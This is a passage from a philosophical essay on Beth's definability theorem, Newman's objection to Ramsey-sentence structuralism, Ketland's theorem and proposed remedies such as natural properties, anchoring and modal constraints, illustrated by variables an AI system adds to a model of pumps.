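In words, x is worn if it belongs to a set that plays the role. When only one set does, "x belongs to every set that plays the role" is equivalent. Two sets satisfy axioms 1 and 2, so with those axioms the formulas give different results. The first gives {p1, p2, p3} and the second gives {p1, p2}. Van Benthem considers this kind of definition too easy to be a threatening reduction, since it only restates the role.

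### Eliminable or underdetermined

If an added variable's role consists of first-order axioms, Beth's theorem implies that the role cannot make it a new quantity with a definite meaning of its own. If the axioms and the base facts settle the variable in every model, a formula in the base variables defines it, so we can eliminate it. If they do not, at least two interpretations fit the same base facts, and some claims about the variable are true under one and false under the other.

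A variable that is only shorthand can still be useful. The order of the real numbers is definable, since x ≤ y exactly when x + z² = y for some real z, but mathematicians still use ≤. Andréka and Németi remark that an implicit definition can be more informative than the explicit one. In their example, the two conditions describe what makes a number even, while the explicit definition for k = 100 only lists the cases.

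The explicit version can also be far too long to use. For example, a model might add a chain of 30 variables, each true when exactly one of its predecessor and a new base variable is true. Written with "and", "or" and "not", each definition mentions the predecessor twice, so substituting the definitions into one another produces 2³⁰ copies of the first variable, more than a billion. A much shorter equivalent formula exists in this case, but Koopmann and colleagues report that no known method always keeps interpolants below exponential size, and that researchers widely conjecture that no method can always keep their size polynomial in the length of the original formulas. Ten Cate and Comer cite a stronger result for first-order logic, that no computable function of the length of the two formulas bounds the length of the shortest interpolant. Van Benthem suggests that a reduction constrains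 us only if we can grasp and manipulate it.

These points support the usefulness of definable variables, but they do not restore the meaning that the label suggested. Under axioms 1 to 4, W picks out the pumps that leak and have an alarm on. The axioms do not settle whether those are the pumps with scored bearings, and a mechanic would have to open them to find out.

Axioms probably leave most theoretical terms in science open to more than one interpretation. Van Benthem says that observable facts seldom determine such terms, apart from those introduced for mathematical convenience. But some terms are less open than others. Under Axioms 1 and 2, the tightest bounds on W are "both alarms on" and "at least one alarm on", so W is open only for pumps with exactly one alarm on. Resistance has a definite value in every state except zero flow. In first-order logic, such tightest bounds need not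 exist, because a formula can have infinitely many consequences in the vocabulary without the new term that no single sentence sums up.

Sometimes the axioms leave only a few possible interpretations of W. Lars Svenonius proved a theorem, which van Benthem discusses, about the case where, in every model, each rearrangement of the objects that preserves the base relations also preserves W. In that case, the axioms imply that W matches one of finitely many explicit definitions. Suppose the worn pumps are either exactly those with the vibration alarm on or exactly those with it off. We could then tell which definition holds by checking the alarm on one pump that we know to be worn.

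The test also works on whole claims. Although Axioms 1 and 2 do not define "worn", they define "worn, with both alarms on", because every pump with both alarms on is worn. Someone who needs only that claim can use it without resolving the case of p3. The dilemma is therefore an objection to the idea that a role always gives a variable one complete meaning, but a much weaker objection to using the variable where its axioms settle the answer.

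### New objects

W only sorted pumps that were already in the model. An AI system may also add objects, and sometimes a new property requires them. Van Benthem's example starts from the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and the relation "less than". It adds a property A and requires that something has A, and that for everything with A, something smaller also has A. No set of these numbers meets both requirements, since every non-empty set of them has a smallest member. Yet every first-order consequence of the theory about "less than" is true of the numbers. So checking all those consequences is not enough to show that the Ramsey sentence is true. The theory can hold only if we add objects, which we can do without changing the truth of any first-order sentence about "less than". With five pumps, we could not add objects without changing the truth of some first-order sentence, because first-order logic can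 describe a finite collection completely.

Suppose next that the system adds bearings as new objects, and a relation "belongs to" between bearings and pumps. Two models can now agree about all the pumps but contain different things as bearings. Andréka, Madarász and Németi (2008), in *Defining new universes in many-sorted logic*, therefore compare models by *isomorphisms*, one-to-one matchings of objects that preserve every relation. They say that axioms implicitly define the new objects if, between any two models that agree on the old part, there is exactly one isomorphism that leaves the old objects in place. They argue that first-order axioms cannot determine the new objects any more precisely, since any isomorphic copy satisfies the same axioms.

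If no axiom limits the number of bearings, two models may have different numbers of them, in which case no isomorphism exists between the models. If every pump has exactly two bearings and every bearing belongs to one pump, isomorphisms exist, but the bearings of each pump can be matched in two ways, which gives 2⁵ = 32 matchings for the five pumps. If the system adds a property "front" that exactly one bearing of each pump has, only one matching remains, and the axioms implicitly define the bearings.

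Andréka and colleagues extend Beth's theorem to axioms that introduce new objects. If the axioms implicitly define the new objects, those objects can also be explicitly defined from the old ones, much as the points of a plane can be defined as pairs of numbers. For example, if each pump has exactly one bearing, each pump can represent its own bearing. The axioms are true under this interpretation, even though a real bearing is only one part of its pump.

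## Newman's objection: structure alone says little more than number

The axioms about bearings are true when each pump represents its own bearing, because they constrain only how things are related. In 1928 Max Newman argued that such a constraint rules out almost nothing when neither the things nor the relations are known. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's 1927 book *The Analysis of Matter*.

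### Russell's claim

Russell distinguished percepts, which are what people see, hear and feel, from the unperceived events that cause them. He assumed that different percepts have different causes, so when someone hears two notes at once, two physically different stimuli have reached the ear. Because people can order notes from low to high, he inferred that the stimuli also form a series, ordered by some character that corresponds to pitch but whose nature we cannot know. He concluded that we know both the qualities and the structure of our percepts, but only the structure of everything else.

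Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this with what a blind man could learn about a picture from hearing it described. He found the view attractive, partly because Russell had a precise definition of structure. Two collections, each with a relation among its members, have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one collection are related exactly when their partners are. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a dot is nothing like a person and a line is nothing like acquaintance.

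On Russell's view, all we can assert about the unperceived world is that some relation R among its members gives it a certain structure W, and we cannot say what R is. Such an assertion is in effect a Ramsey sentence in which no term keeps its meaning, although Ramsey wrote his paper a year after Newman's.

### Any collection carries any structure

Newman's argument has four steps:

1. If we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we know only that some relation gives it the structure W.
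2. A relation, by Russell's own definition, is the set of all pairs (or longer lists) of things that meet some condition. Any set of pairs qualifies, since one can write the condition as a list.
3. In any collection with the right number of members, some set of pairs has the structure W.
4. Hence all we know about the unperceived world is how many things it contains.

Russell called the relation "causal continuity". Newman replied that the name does not help, because if we knew directly what causal continuity was, we would know something about the world besides its structure.

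For an example of step 3, let W be a directed cycle of four steps: 1 bears the relation to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1, and no other pair is related. Take any four objects, such as a bolt, a cup, a lamp and the Moon. The set

{(bolt, cup), (cup, lamp), (lamp, Moon), (Moon, bolt)}

is a relation among them with the structure W. Five other relations have it too. We can write the four objects in 24 orders and close each list into a cycle, but lists that differ only in their starting point give the same cycle, which leaves 24/4 = 6. Starting from the bolt, the other objects can follow in the order cup, lamp, Moon; cup, Moon, lamp; lamp, cup, Moon; lamp, Moon, cup; Moon, cup, lamp; or Moon, lamp, cup. So if someone tells us that these four objects stand in some relation that forms a four-step cycle, we learn nothing that we could not have learned by counting them.

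Newman regarded step 3 as clearly true and did not prove it in general. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), sketches the proof. Let D be a collection with a relation R, and let X be any collection at least as large as D. Then there is a function φ from D to X that never sends two members of D to the same member of X. Define a relation on X by copying R across:

Rᵠ = {(φ(d), φ(e)) : (d, e) ∈ R}

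This is the *push-forward* of R along φ. By definition, if d bears R to e, then φ(d) bears Rᵠ to φ(e). Conversely, suppose φ(d) bears Rᵠ to φ(e). Then R contains some pair (d′, e′) with φ(d′) = φ(d) and φ(e′) = φ(e). Since φ is one-to-one, d′ = d and e′ = e, so d bears R to e. The part of X that φ reaches therefore has the same structure under Rᵠ as D has under R.

The construction also works for properties, for relations with three or more places, and for several relations at once. If D and X are equally large, φ can map D onto the whole of X, and then every sentence about R that is true of D is true of X when we read R as Rᵠ. The size condition is also necessary, because no part of X can have the structure of D if X has fewer members than D.

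Call a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, like the list of four pairs above, and otherwise call it real. Newman argued that Russell could not meet the objection by requiring the relation that gives the world its structure to be real, because real relations are almost as easy to find. Suppose that there are four events and that we name them a, α, β and γ. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is not a mere list, and it connects a with each of the other three. With suitable names, we can produce a real relation for any structure in the same way. This argument assumes that we can name every event. Newman justified the assumption by noting that the structure W is known, so we can name the points on a map of W and give each event the name of its point.

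Russell would then have had to require that the relation be important. Newman thought this hopeless, because we would have to compare the importance of relations while knowing only which things they connect. In a 1928 book, Rudolf Carnap tried to define all scientific concepts by structure alone and ran into the same difficulty. He saw that rearranging the basic elements yields other relations with the same structure, so he proposed admitting only "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that people can experience. He could not define "founded", so he suggested treating it as a basic concept of logic. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman agree with Newman that such a condition cannot be purely logical.

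Newman still thought that some questions about structure, such as whether matter consists of atoms, are real questions that people have to answer from evidence. The London Underground is atomic in his sense, because the best way to describe it is to give the design of each station and then a map that shows each station as a dot. He argued that such questions have content only if we know at least one relation directly, such as what it means for two unperceived events to be close together in space and time. The claim that events have a certain structure under that relation could then be false.

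### Russell's concession

Russell agreed in a letter to Newman dated 24 April 1928, which he later reprinted in his autobiography. He wrote that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was somewhat ashamed of not having noticed this. He added that he had not really meant them, and had always assumed that unperceived events are continuous with percepts in space and time. An unperceived event could then overlap a percept, and he thought people could perceive overlap. He thus accepted the kind of relation Newman had said he needed. His only reservation was that a claim about the number of things in the world is not quite trivial if the number is finite.

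Champagne (2012), in *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, doubts that the point was new to Russell. In 1919 Russell had paired the first ten integers with their doubles and remarked that one can vary such pairings endlessly. In that passage he uses the kind of matching that the push-forward needs, but he does not draw Newman's conclusion about what someone who knows only structure can know.

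Demopoulos and Friedman say that Russell gave up the claim that our knowledge of unperceived events is purely structural, but never explained how, on his theory, we could know anything else about them. They also separate Newman's problem from one that Russell had already answered. The points of geometry can be places in space or lists of real numbers. Russell could rule out the numbers because only the places are connected with our percepts. This settles which collection a theory is about. Newman's problem is the further question of which of the many relations on that collection the theory is about.

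### From relations to theories

A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces its theoretical terms with variables but keeps the terms that scientists can apply by observation. In 1985 Demopoulos and Friedman argued that keeping these terms helps less against Newman's objection than one might expect. They claimed that if a theory is consistent and all its purely observational consequences are true, then set theory guarantees that its Ramsey sentence is true, provided there is the right number of objects. They concluded that replacing theoretical terms with variables "trivializes physics".

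Ketland stated the claim precisely and corrected it. His framework has two sorts of objects, observable and unobservable. Observational relations hold among observable objects, theoretical relations hold among unobservable objects, and mixed relations connect the two sorts. The Ramsey sentence keeps the observational terms and replaces the theoretical and mixed terms with variables. It still mentions unobservable objects, since "there is an unobservable object that..." contains no theoretical or mixed term to replace.

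Suppose the five pumps are sealed, so nobody can see inside them, and an AI system adds bearings to the model with three axioms: (1) each pump has exactly one bearing, and each unobservable object is the bearing of exactly one pump; (2) every pump with both alarms on has a worn bearing; and (3) every pump with a worn bearing has at least one alarm on. The alarm terms are observational, "worn" is theoretical because it now applies to bearings, and "is the bearing of" is mixed.

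Ketland's theorem uses three phrases about models:

- A model is *full* if "there is a set" and "there is a relation" range over all sets and relations of the appropriate sort on its objects, and not over a selection of them.
- It is *empirically correct* if we can match its observable objects one to one with the real ones so that every observational relation holds in the model exactly where it holds in reality.
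- It is *T-cardinality correct* if it has as many unobservable objects as there really are.

According to the theorem, the Ramsey sentence of a theory is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is empirically correct and T-cardinality correct.

One direction is easy. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the real objects satisfy the axioms, and those relations, together with the real objects and the real observational relations, form a full model that meets both conditions.

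The other direction uses the push-forward. Let the model have the numbers 1 to 5 as pumps, with alarms as in the record, and the letters a to e as bearings. Its bearing relation Y pairs 1 with a, 2 with b and so on, and its set X of worn bearings is {a, b}. Because the model is empirically correct, there is a matching φ from the numbers to the real pumps that preserves the alarms. Because the model is T-cardinality correct, there is a matching ψ from the letters to the real unobservable objects. Now copy the relations across:

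Y* = {(φ(x), ψ(y)) : (x, y) ∈ Y}

X* = {ψ(y) : y ∈ X}

The real objects, with the real alarms, Y* and X*, have exactly the same structure as the model, so the axioms and the Ramsey sentence are true of them.

The proof does not require the unobservable objects to be bearings. Suppose the pumps have no bearings because their shafts float on magnets, and that the five unobservable objects are grains of sand under the floor. Matching the grains with the letters still makes the Ramsey sentence true, but the theory as the engineers understand it is false, since no grain of sand is the bearing of a pump.

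Ketland's correction shows that a theory may have no empirically correct model even if "all its purely observational consequences are true", a condition he calls *weak* empirical adequacy. His original counterexample is a theory of truth for arithmetic, but his *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* (2009) cites a simpler one that van Benthem published in 1978. In that example, as with the property A on the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, all the theory's first-order consequences about the order are true, but no set of the numbers satisfies its axioms, so the Ramsey sentence is false.

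Ketland proved that when the whole domain is finite, a Ramsey sentence is true exactly when all the theory's first-order consequences in the kept vocabulary are true. Demopoulos and Friedman's claim is therefore correct for a plant with a fixed number of pumps and parts. For a model that quantifies over all moments of time or all real numbers, a verifier would have to establish more than the truth of those consequences to show that the Ramsey sentence is true.

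### What the theorem supports

Newman's objection can mean that a theory's existence claim is nearly trivial, that its new terms have no fixed reference, or that the theory is false or useless. People often treat these three claims as a single verdict. Ketland's theorem establishes only the first, and it does not show that the existence claim is entirely trivial.

If a theory's Ramsey sentence keeps the observational terms, it is more than a claim about how many objects there are. Ketland's *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) criticises the philosopher John Worrall for presenting the objection as if any theory's Ramsey sentence would be true once there were enough objects. If the AI system adds the axiom that every pump with a worn bearing leaks oil, and p1 is dry, the Ramsey sentence is false however many objects there are. It becomes a claim about number alone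 only if we also replace the terms for alarms and oil.

The theorem does show that, beyond fitting the observable facts, the Ramsey sentence requires only the right number of unobservable objects. This is a serious problem for *structural realism*, which Worrall introduced in 1989. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains, he wanted a position between believing everything in a successful theory and believing only its observable part. He pointed out that the mathematical form of Fresnel's optics survived when physicists replaced Fresnel's solid ether with Maxwell's electromagnetic field, and suggested that we should believe in the structure. If the Ramsey sentence expresses that structure, believing in the structure is hardly different from believing that the theory fits the observable facts.

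The theorem is about whether a realizer exists, not how many there are, so it does not directly concern reference. But its proof shows how to make more realizers. We can match five unobservable objects with five letters in 120 ways, each giving a different relation for "is the bearing of". The bearing of p3 may be worn or not, so the theory has 240 realizers. Even if the pumps do have bearings, the axioms cannot distinguish the true pairing of pumps and bearings from the other 119.

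Newman's objection applies much less to a variable that classifies base objects, which people can already identify, than to one that introduces new objects and new relations among them. Only four of the 120 rearrangements of the five pumps preserve the alarm record, because we can swap p1 with p2, p4 with p5, both pairs or neither, but cannot move p3. None of the four changes the narrow set {p1, p2} or the wide set {p1, p2, p3}, so the original term W, which sorted pumps, still has just two interpretations. With enough axioms it has one.

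Newman's objection is that a theory's Ramsey sentence can be true much more easily than the theory itself. It does not show that the theory is false. If the pumps have bearings and the bearings are worn as the axioms require, both the theory and its Ramsey sentence are true. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude only that an account on which theoretical claims are true almost automatically must be wrong about theoretical knowledge, since people discover the structure of the world rather than stipulate it.

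Nor does it follow that the Ramsey sentence is useless, because it has all the theory's consequences in the base vocabulary. *Ramsification and inductive inference* (Raatikainen 2012) reviews a separate reason to worry about its usefulness, an argument that replacing the terms may destroy inductive links between theory and observation. For example, a mechanic who takes two alarms as evidence of wear may expect metal filings in the oil, though no axiom mentions filings. Someone who believes only that some set contains the pumps with both alarms on has no such reason to expect them.

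### Premises a critic may deny

In a follow-up, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II*, Ketland lists the points he thinks people can question: how to formalise theories, how to define empirical adequacy, and what the quantifiers over sets and relations range over. He expects the conclusion to survive most changes to these. The range of the quantifiers is the most promising point on which to challenge it.

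The push-forward of a relation is a set of pairs, and the proof works only if "there is a relation" covers that set, however arbitrary it is. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) works out what happens if the quantifiers range only over a chosen family of sets. The number of objects then no longer determines whether a theory's Ramsey sentence is true. For example, a theory might say that there is exactly one thing and that it is R. In a domain with one object, the theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the family contains the set of that object, and false if the family is empty.

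If any family of sets is allowed, the Ramsey sentence is too sensitive to wording. "Some pump is worn" and "some pump is not sound" are the same theory if "sound" means "not worn". But if the family contains only the set of all pumps, the Ramsey sentence of the first is true and that of the second is false, since no set in the family leaves out a pump. *Ramsey equivalence* therefore considers only families that contain every set definable from their members. This fixes the example, but triviality returns if we can name every object, because "x is p1 or x is p4" then defines a set, and longer lists define the others.

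Without names, the result depends on how finely the base vocabulary can distinguish objects. The alarms sort the five pumps into three groups, {p1, p2}, {p3} and {p4, p5}, so a formula about alarms can define only 8 of the 32 sets of pumps. If the quantifier ranges over those 8, the axiom "exactly one pump with both alarms on is worn" has no realizer, whereas over all 32 it has many. The restriction makes a difference for this axiom but not for axioms 1 and 2, since the narrow set and the wide set are both among the 8. It also rules out less as the vocabulary grows. Philosophers Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi pointed out in 2006 that if every object has some property that nothing else has, then every set of objects again corresponds to a description, if we allow long enough descriptions. Giving each pump its own serial number would be enough. Ketland thinks one can avoid his conclusion only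 by letting the quantifiers range over natural relations alone, which means assuming that the world is divided into natural kinds.

The division into observational and theoretical terms can also be challenged. In Ketland's example, a thumb is part of a hand, a blood cell is part of a thumb, and a molecule is part of a blood cell, so "part of" relates observable things to each other, observable things to unobservable ones, and unobservable things to each other. His two-sorted framework has to split it into three relations, which he admits is artificial. If we keep it as one observational term, a version of the theorem still holds, but its condition is no longer that the theory fits what people can observe, since some "observational" sentences will be about molecules.

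This difficulty matters less for variables that an AI system adds, because the proof in *Ramsey equivalence* does not depend on observability or on two sorts of objects. We can divide a theory's terms however we like into those we keep and those we replace. Any structure that agrees with some model of the theory on the kept terms makes the Ramsey sentence true. For an extended model, we keep the base variables and replace the added ones. The base variables don't have to be observable, as long as their meanings are settled.

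Critics have also asked why Ketland replaces the mixed terms. Pierre Cruse argued in 2005 that they should count as observational, and Melia and Saatsi argued that a structural realist may keep terms such as "is part of" and "is located in". In the bearing example, keeping "is the bearing of" rules out the grains of sand, because the objects must really be the pumps' bearings. This reduces the number of realizers from 240 to two, which differ only over the bearing of p3.

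Ketland replies with a modified theorem. If we keep the mixed terms, the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a full model that matches reality on both the observational and the mixed relations. He concedes that the sentence now depends on facts about unobservable objects, but the relations purely among those objects remain as unconstrained as before. Demopoulos has given a similar answer. *Ramsey equivalence* generalizes the point: the objection applies to exactly as much of the vocabulary as we replace. This is a problem for the structural realist, but an engineer can take it as advice to settle the meaning of the term that connects new objects to old ones, because that term provides much of the constraint on the new objects.

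### Putnam's permutation argument

About fifty years after Newman, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a closely related argument, apparently without knowing of Newman's. His *Realism and Reason* (1977) used it against the view that even an ideal theory, one that meets every test people could apply, might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* sets out the steps. If the ideal theory is consistent, a standard theorem of logic provides a model of it. If the world is infinite and the theory implies that it is, another theorem provides a model the same size as the world. We can then match the objects in that model one to one with the objects in the world, and let each term apply to the counterparts of the objects it applies to in the model. The theory is true on that interpretation.

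The last step is the push-forward. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that Putnam begins with a consistent set of sentences, whereas Newman begins with a structure. They consider Newman's result formally stronger because even a complete description of the structure, not just a list of the true first-order sentences, leaves reference open.

Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, distinguishes this kind of reasoning from Putnam's *permutation argument*, which starts from an interpretation that is already in place. Any permutation of the objects gives a new interpretation, in which each term applies to whatever the permutation puts in place of the objects it used to apply to. If the permutation swaps p1 and p4, for example, the name "p1" now stands for p4, "vibration alarm on" applies to p2, p3 and p4, and "heat alarm on" applies to p2 and p4. The sentence "p1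 has both alarms on" is still true, because it is now about p4, which is in both sets. Every other sentence keeps its truth value for the same reason.

Putnam extended this to possible situations in a 1981 book. He defined "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that, when some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. He chose their definitions in the remaining situations so that "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the situations where "a cat is on a mat" is true. So even knowing in which possible situations a sentence is true does not settle what its words refer to.

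Newman's objection, as Demopoulos and Friedman applied it to theories, keeps the base terms fixed and rearranges only what the new terms apply to. It doesn't allow swapping p1 and p4, because that would change which pumps have their alarms on. Putnam's permutation rearranges what the base terms apply to as well, so it calls "vibration alarm" into question as much as "worn", and it would apply equally to a model with no added variables. Newman's objection is therefore the relevant one for an engineer who trusts the bell because of its wiring and doubts only the variable that the AI system introduced.

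## What could be added to structure so that it picks out one thing

Newman's argument succeeds because "there is a relation" covers every set of pairs, however arbitrary, and because we know only the relation's structure. Some philosophers have tried to block it by admitting only natural properties as realizers, and some by keeping certain relations out of the quantifier because people already understand them. Others require realizers to support laws, or hold that a term refers through causal contact or use.

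Most people who proposed additions to structure wanted to save structural realism. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, draws two tests from that aim. A reply to Newman's objection must not depend on the theory's interpreted claims about unobservable things, because a structural realist does not accept those. It must also avoid the kinds of claims that later science has often overturned, because structural realists hope to believe only what survives such changes. An engineer judging an AI system's variable may use any knowledge, structural or not, but still faces the questions behind the two tests: how anyone can tell that the extra condition holds, and how often people have been wrong about similar conditions.

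### Natural properties

In a 1984 reply to Putnam, David Lewis argued that some classes of things are more natural than others, and that this is a fact about the world, not about language. Electrons resemble one another in a way that the items on an arbitrary list do not. He held that when several interpretations make a theory true, the correct one assigns the most natural classes to the theory's terms. Putnam had anticipated this kind of argument. He objected that "only natural classes count" is just one more sentence, and that a permutation can reinterpret the word "natural" along with all the others. Lewis answered that the restriction could be a fact about how reference works, which would hold whether or not the theory stated it.

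Suppose mechanics open the five pumps and find scored bearings only in p1 and p2. The narrow set {p1, p2} then contains exactly the pumps with a scored bearing, while the wide set {p1, p2, p3} may correspond to no property more natural than "has a scored bearing or is p3". If only natural properties count, the wide set is excluded, and axioms 1 and 2 have a single realizer without another axiom. Restricting Lewis's definitions to natural kinds, as Schurz does, would have the same effect.

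The restriction does not always leave exactly one realizer. If p1, p2 and p3 all have bent shafts, the wide set is natural too, and the two candidates tie. If a scored bearing set off the alarms in p1 but a faulty cable set them off in p2, there may be no natural realizer. If there is none, the Ramsey sentence is false, although it would be true if the quantifier ranged over all sets. An engineer would want to know this, because it means one variable covers two different faults.

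The strongest objection is that somebody has to say which properties are natural. The philosopher Stathis Psillos argued in 1999 that nobody can do this from the structure alone, because one must know what the relations are before one can set that knowledge aside and study their structure. Smithson adds a worry from Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi. Being green and being hot once looked like natural properties, but each turned out to cover several different physical conditions, and the same could happen to having mass. Jonathan Schaffer has suggested counting as natural whatever properties scientists use to understand the world, but scientists once used properties of the ether. Lewis later linked fundamental natural properties to fundamental causal powers, which would give physicists a way to discover them. Schaffer doubts that physicists have discovered them.

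In *Ramsey equivalence*, Dewar doubts that naturalness lies outside structure. Someone who knows a mathematical group knows that one set of triples, those of the form (g, h, g·h), has a special status that most sets of triples lack. Some sets are therefore privileged in any genuine structure. This answers the objection that a structural realist may not speak of natural properties, but Psillos's practical point still stands, because knowing that some sets of pumps are privileged is not enough to identify which ones.

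For a variable added by an AI, the reply would require people to agree in advance on the kinds of property the variable may stand for, such as conditions of a single part that a mechanic can inspect. If none of these fits the role, the variable counts as uninterpreted. People who know pumps have to write the list, because if the AI system wrote it while adding the variable, "natural" would be just another label the system had added. Having a program choose the realizer with the shortest definition would not work either, since length depends on the vocabulary. In a language with a single word for "has a scored bearing or is p3", the wider set would have the shorter definition.

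### Relations that people already understand

Russell's own answer was that we know some relations directly. Pashby, in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, thinks this explains why Russell conceded Newman's point so calmly and never revised his theory in print. Russell already held that people perceive some relations, which was enough to avoid triviality if he took relations "in intension".

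The *extension* of a relation is the set of pairs (or longer lists) it holds of, and its *intension* is what the relation is. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, repeat the standard example that every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different intensions. They also point out that an extension rules out some intensions. Planarian flatworms have a pharynx but neither a heart nor a kidney, so "creature with a pharynx" has a different extension.

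In *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (2006), Melia and Saatsi extended the idea to modern theories by proposing to keep the mixed terms. They argued that someone who understands "has mass" may go on using it for unobservable things. Each term kept this way is an anchor, as "is the bearing of" was when it cut the realizers for the sealed pumps from 240 to two.

Each added anchor reduces the number of realizers. Suppose the engineer does not understand "is the bearing of" in general but can identify particular bearings, perhaps by X-ray. With no bearing identified, all 240 realizers remain. Identifying one bearing leaves 4! = 24 ways to match the others, and p3's bearing may be worn or not, so 48 realizers remain. After two identifications there are 12, after three there are 4, and after four there are 2, because the last bearing can belong only to the last pump. Someone still has to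 inspect p3's bearing for wear to decide between those two.

Other variables need far fewer anchors. Suppose an AI system describes a row of plates inside a sealed machine. It adds a temperature for each plate and a conductance k > 0, the same for every pair of neighbours. Engineers can measure only the heat that flows between neighbours, 100 watts from plate 1 to plate 2 and 50 watts from plate 2 to plate 3. The axioms are

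100 = k(T₁ − T₂)

50 = k(T₂ − T₃)

The flows stay the same if we multiply all the temperatures by the same positive number a, add the same number b to each, and divide k by a, so any solution yields infinitely many others. Two thermometer readings fix a and b. If plate 1 is at 80 °C and plate 2 at 60 °C, then k = 5 and T₃ = 50 °C. Two readings would also be enough for a row of a hundred plates. The number of anchors needed therefore depends on how many independent ways there are to change the added variables without changing the base variables, not on how many variables the AI system adds.

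The anchors suffice when the axioms implicitly define every remaining term from the anchored ones. *Ramsey equivalence* gives a toy theory in which things are red exactly when they consist of "scarlatineal" particles and blue exactly when they consist of "azurean" ones, so anyone who can see colours knows where both kinds of particle are. But by Beth's theorem we can then replace the particle terms with colour terms, and real theories rarely meet this condition. For example, two different particle collisions can set off the same pattern of detectors, since detectors are imperfect and do not fill all of space.

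The main objection to anchoring is that whatever stays unanchored can be interpreted as freely as before. Melia and Saatsi concede that even when the mixed terms are handled carefully, some Ramsey sentences demand too little of the unobservable world. Dewar compares the remedy to rearranging deckchairs. The comparison is fair if the hope is that a few familiar words will secure the meaning of a whole theory, but harsh if the aim is only to make one variable stand for one thing, adding anchors until it does.

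An anchored term must also keep its meaning in the new use. "Contains glucose" might not do so for the hidden compartments in Murphy's models of blood glucose. If it means the same for a compartment as for blood, one can ask where in the body the compartment is. But if it means only that the equations treat the two alike, it does not anchor the compartment's meaning.

The reply would therefore require an AI system to supply enough anchors. Padoa's method can check whether it has, if we count the anchored terms among the base symbols. If a solver still finds two interpretations, the next measurement should be of something on which they differ, such as the bearing of p3.

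### Laws and counterfactuals

A theory of wear implies more than that certain pumps happen to be worn. It also implies that a pump with both alarms on would be worn in other circumstances. Melia and Saatsi rejected natural properties, along with restrictions to intrinsic or qualitative ones, and proposed to write such claims into the Ramsey sentence. Let □ mean "it is physically necessary that". The sentence for axioms 1 and 2 becomes

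∃X □[∀x (V(x) ∧ H(x) → X(x)) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → V(x) ∨ H(x))]

If p1 and p2 are the only pumps made in March, "made in March" satisfies the axioms, but only by accident, since p4 could have had both alarms on without having been made in March. A condition that triggers both alarms is much more likely to satisfy them by necessity.

Zanja Yudell argued in 2010 that this proposal needs the natural properties that Melia and Saatsi had rejected, and an earlier draft of *Ramsey equivalence* proves a general version of the point. In the usual semantics for □, a property is a rule that assigns a set of objects to each possible situation. Any rule will do, so one can pick a realizer separately for each situation and declare the whole patchwork to be a property:

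| Possible situation | Pumps with both alarms on | Pumps with one alarm on | Set that X picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | p1, p2 | p3 | {p1, p2} |
| Second | p4 | p1, p5 | {p4, p5} |
| Third | None | p2 | {p2} |

Each set in the last column satisfies both axioms in its own situation, so X satisfies them in all three. X need not be a condition of pumps that a mechanic would recognize. According to the theorem, the modal sentence is true if, in every possible situation, the base facts fit some model of the theory with the right number of objects. The converse holds because a realizer in a situation, together with the base facts there, is such a model.

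The □ adds that the theory's base predictions hold as laws. If the AI system adds axiom 3, the modal sentence implies that any pump with both alarms on would leak oil, which is stronger than saying that all such pumps do leak oil. But the □ adds nothing about what X is. To exclude the patchwork, we have to require that X be the same genuine property in every situation, and Yudell concluded that structural realism may need natural properties.

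Smithson's objections concern what people can know. Physicists once took Newton's law of gravitation to hold necessarily for any two masses, but it breaks down for extremely massive bodies. Fresnel's equations for light, the structural realists' favourite example of surviving structure, fail at very high intensities. The equations survived as approximations, but the claim that they held necessarily did not. Necessity also comes in different kinds. The link between an electron's spin and the force it feels in a magnetic field is a law, whereas the link between being water and being H₂O is stricter than a law. Someone who had only the Ramsey sentence could not tell which kind of necessity belonged where, because that requires knowing what the terms mean, which was what was in doubt.

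Another defence starts from the nature of properties. Adlam (2025), in *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism*, favours the view that every property owes its identity at least partly to its role in laws, and suggests that only this modal structure is fundamental. The alternative is that some properties have an identity independent of any role in laws. If there are several such properties, something must distinguish them, usually said to be a *quiddity*, an intrinsic essence independent of anything the property does. But nobody could detect a difference between two quiddities with the same causal profile. One can avoid quiddities by treating position or distance as the only such property, but in general relativity matter helps to determine distances, and some theories of quantum gravity have no fundamental spacetime.

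If a property is nothing more than its complete role in the laws, no two properties can share that role, so there is no question of which one a term refers to. Adlam admits that such views must still explain why the world seems full of things with ordinary qualities, and how there can be relations without things that stand in them. The more pressing problem for an added variable such as W is that its axioms contain only a tiny part of the role that wear plays in the world, and other properties can share that part. An AI system would have to add a great deal of physics to the model before the argument applied.

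*Modal structure* may still be all that science can discover. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses invariant mechanisms as a working definition of truth and links this to structural realism through a thought experiment from the philosopher Moritz Schlick, in which an intelligent being in an inverted world would find exactly the same natural laws as we do. Whatever the inversion changed would make no difference to when a pump fails, so a safety engineer could ignore it.

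To meet the causal version of the reply, an AI system should state what changing Z would affect and which operation would change Z, described in terms that don't depend on the model. "Replacing the bearing sets Z to 0" does this, because mechanics know how to replace a bearing. "Setting Z to 0 silences the alarms" is not enough, because it describes the operation only by its effect in the model. Once the operation is specified, what experiments using it can distinguish is a statistical question.

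### Causal contact

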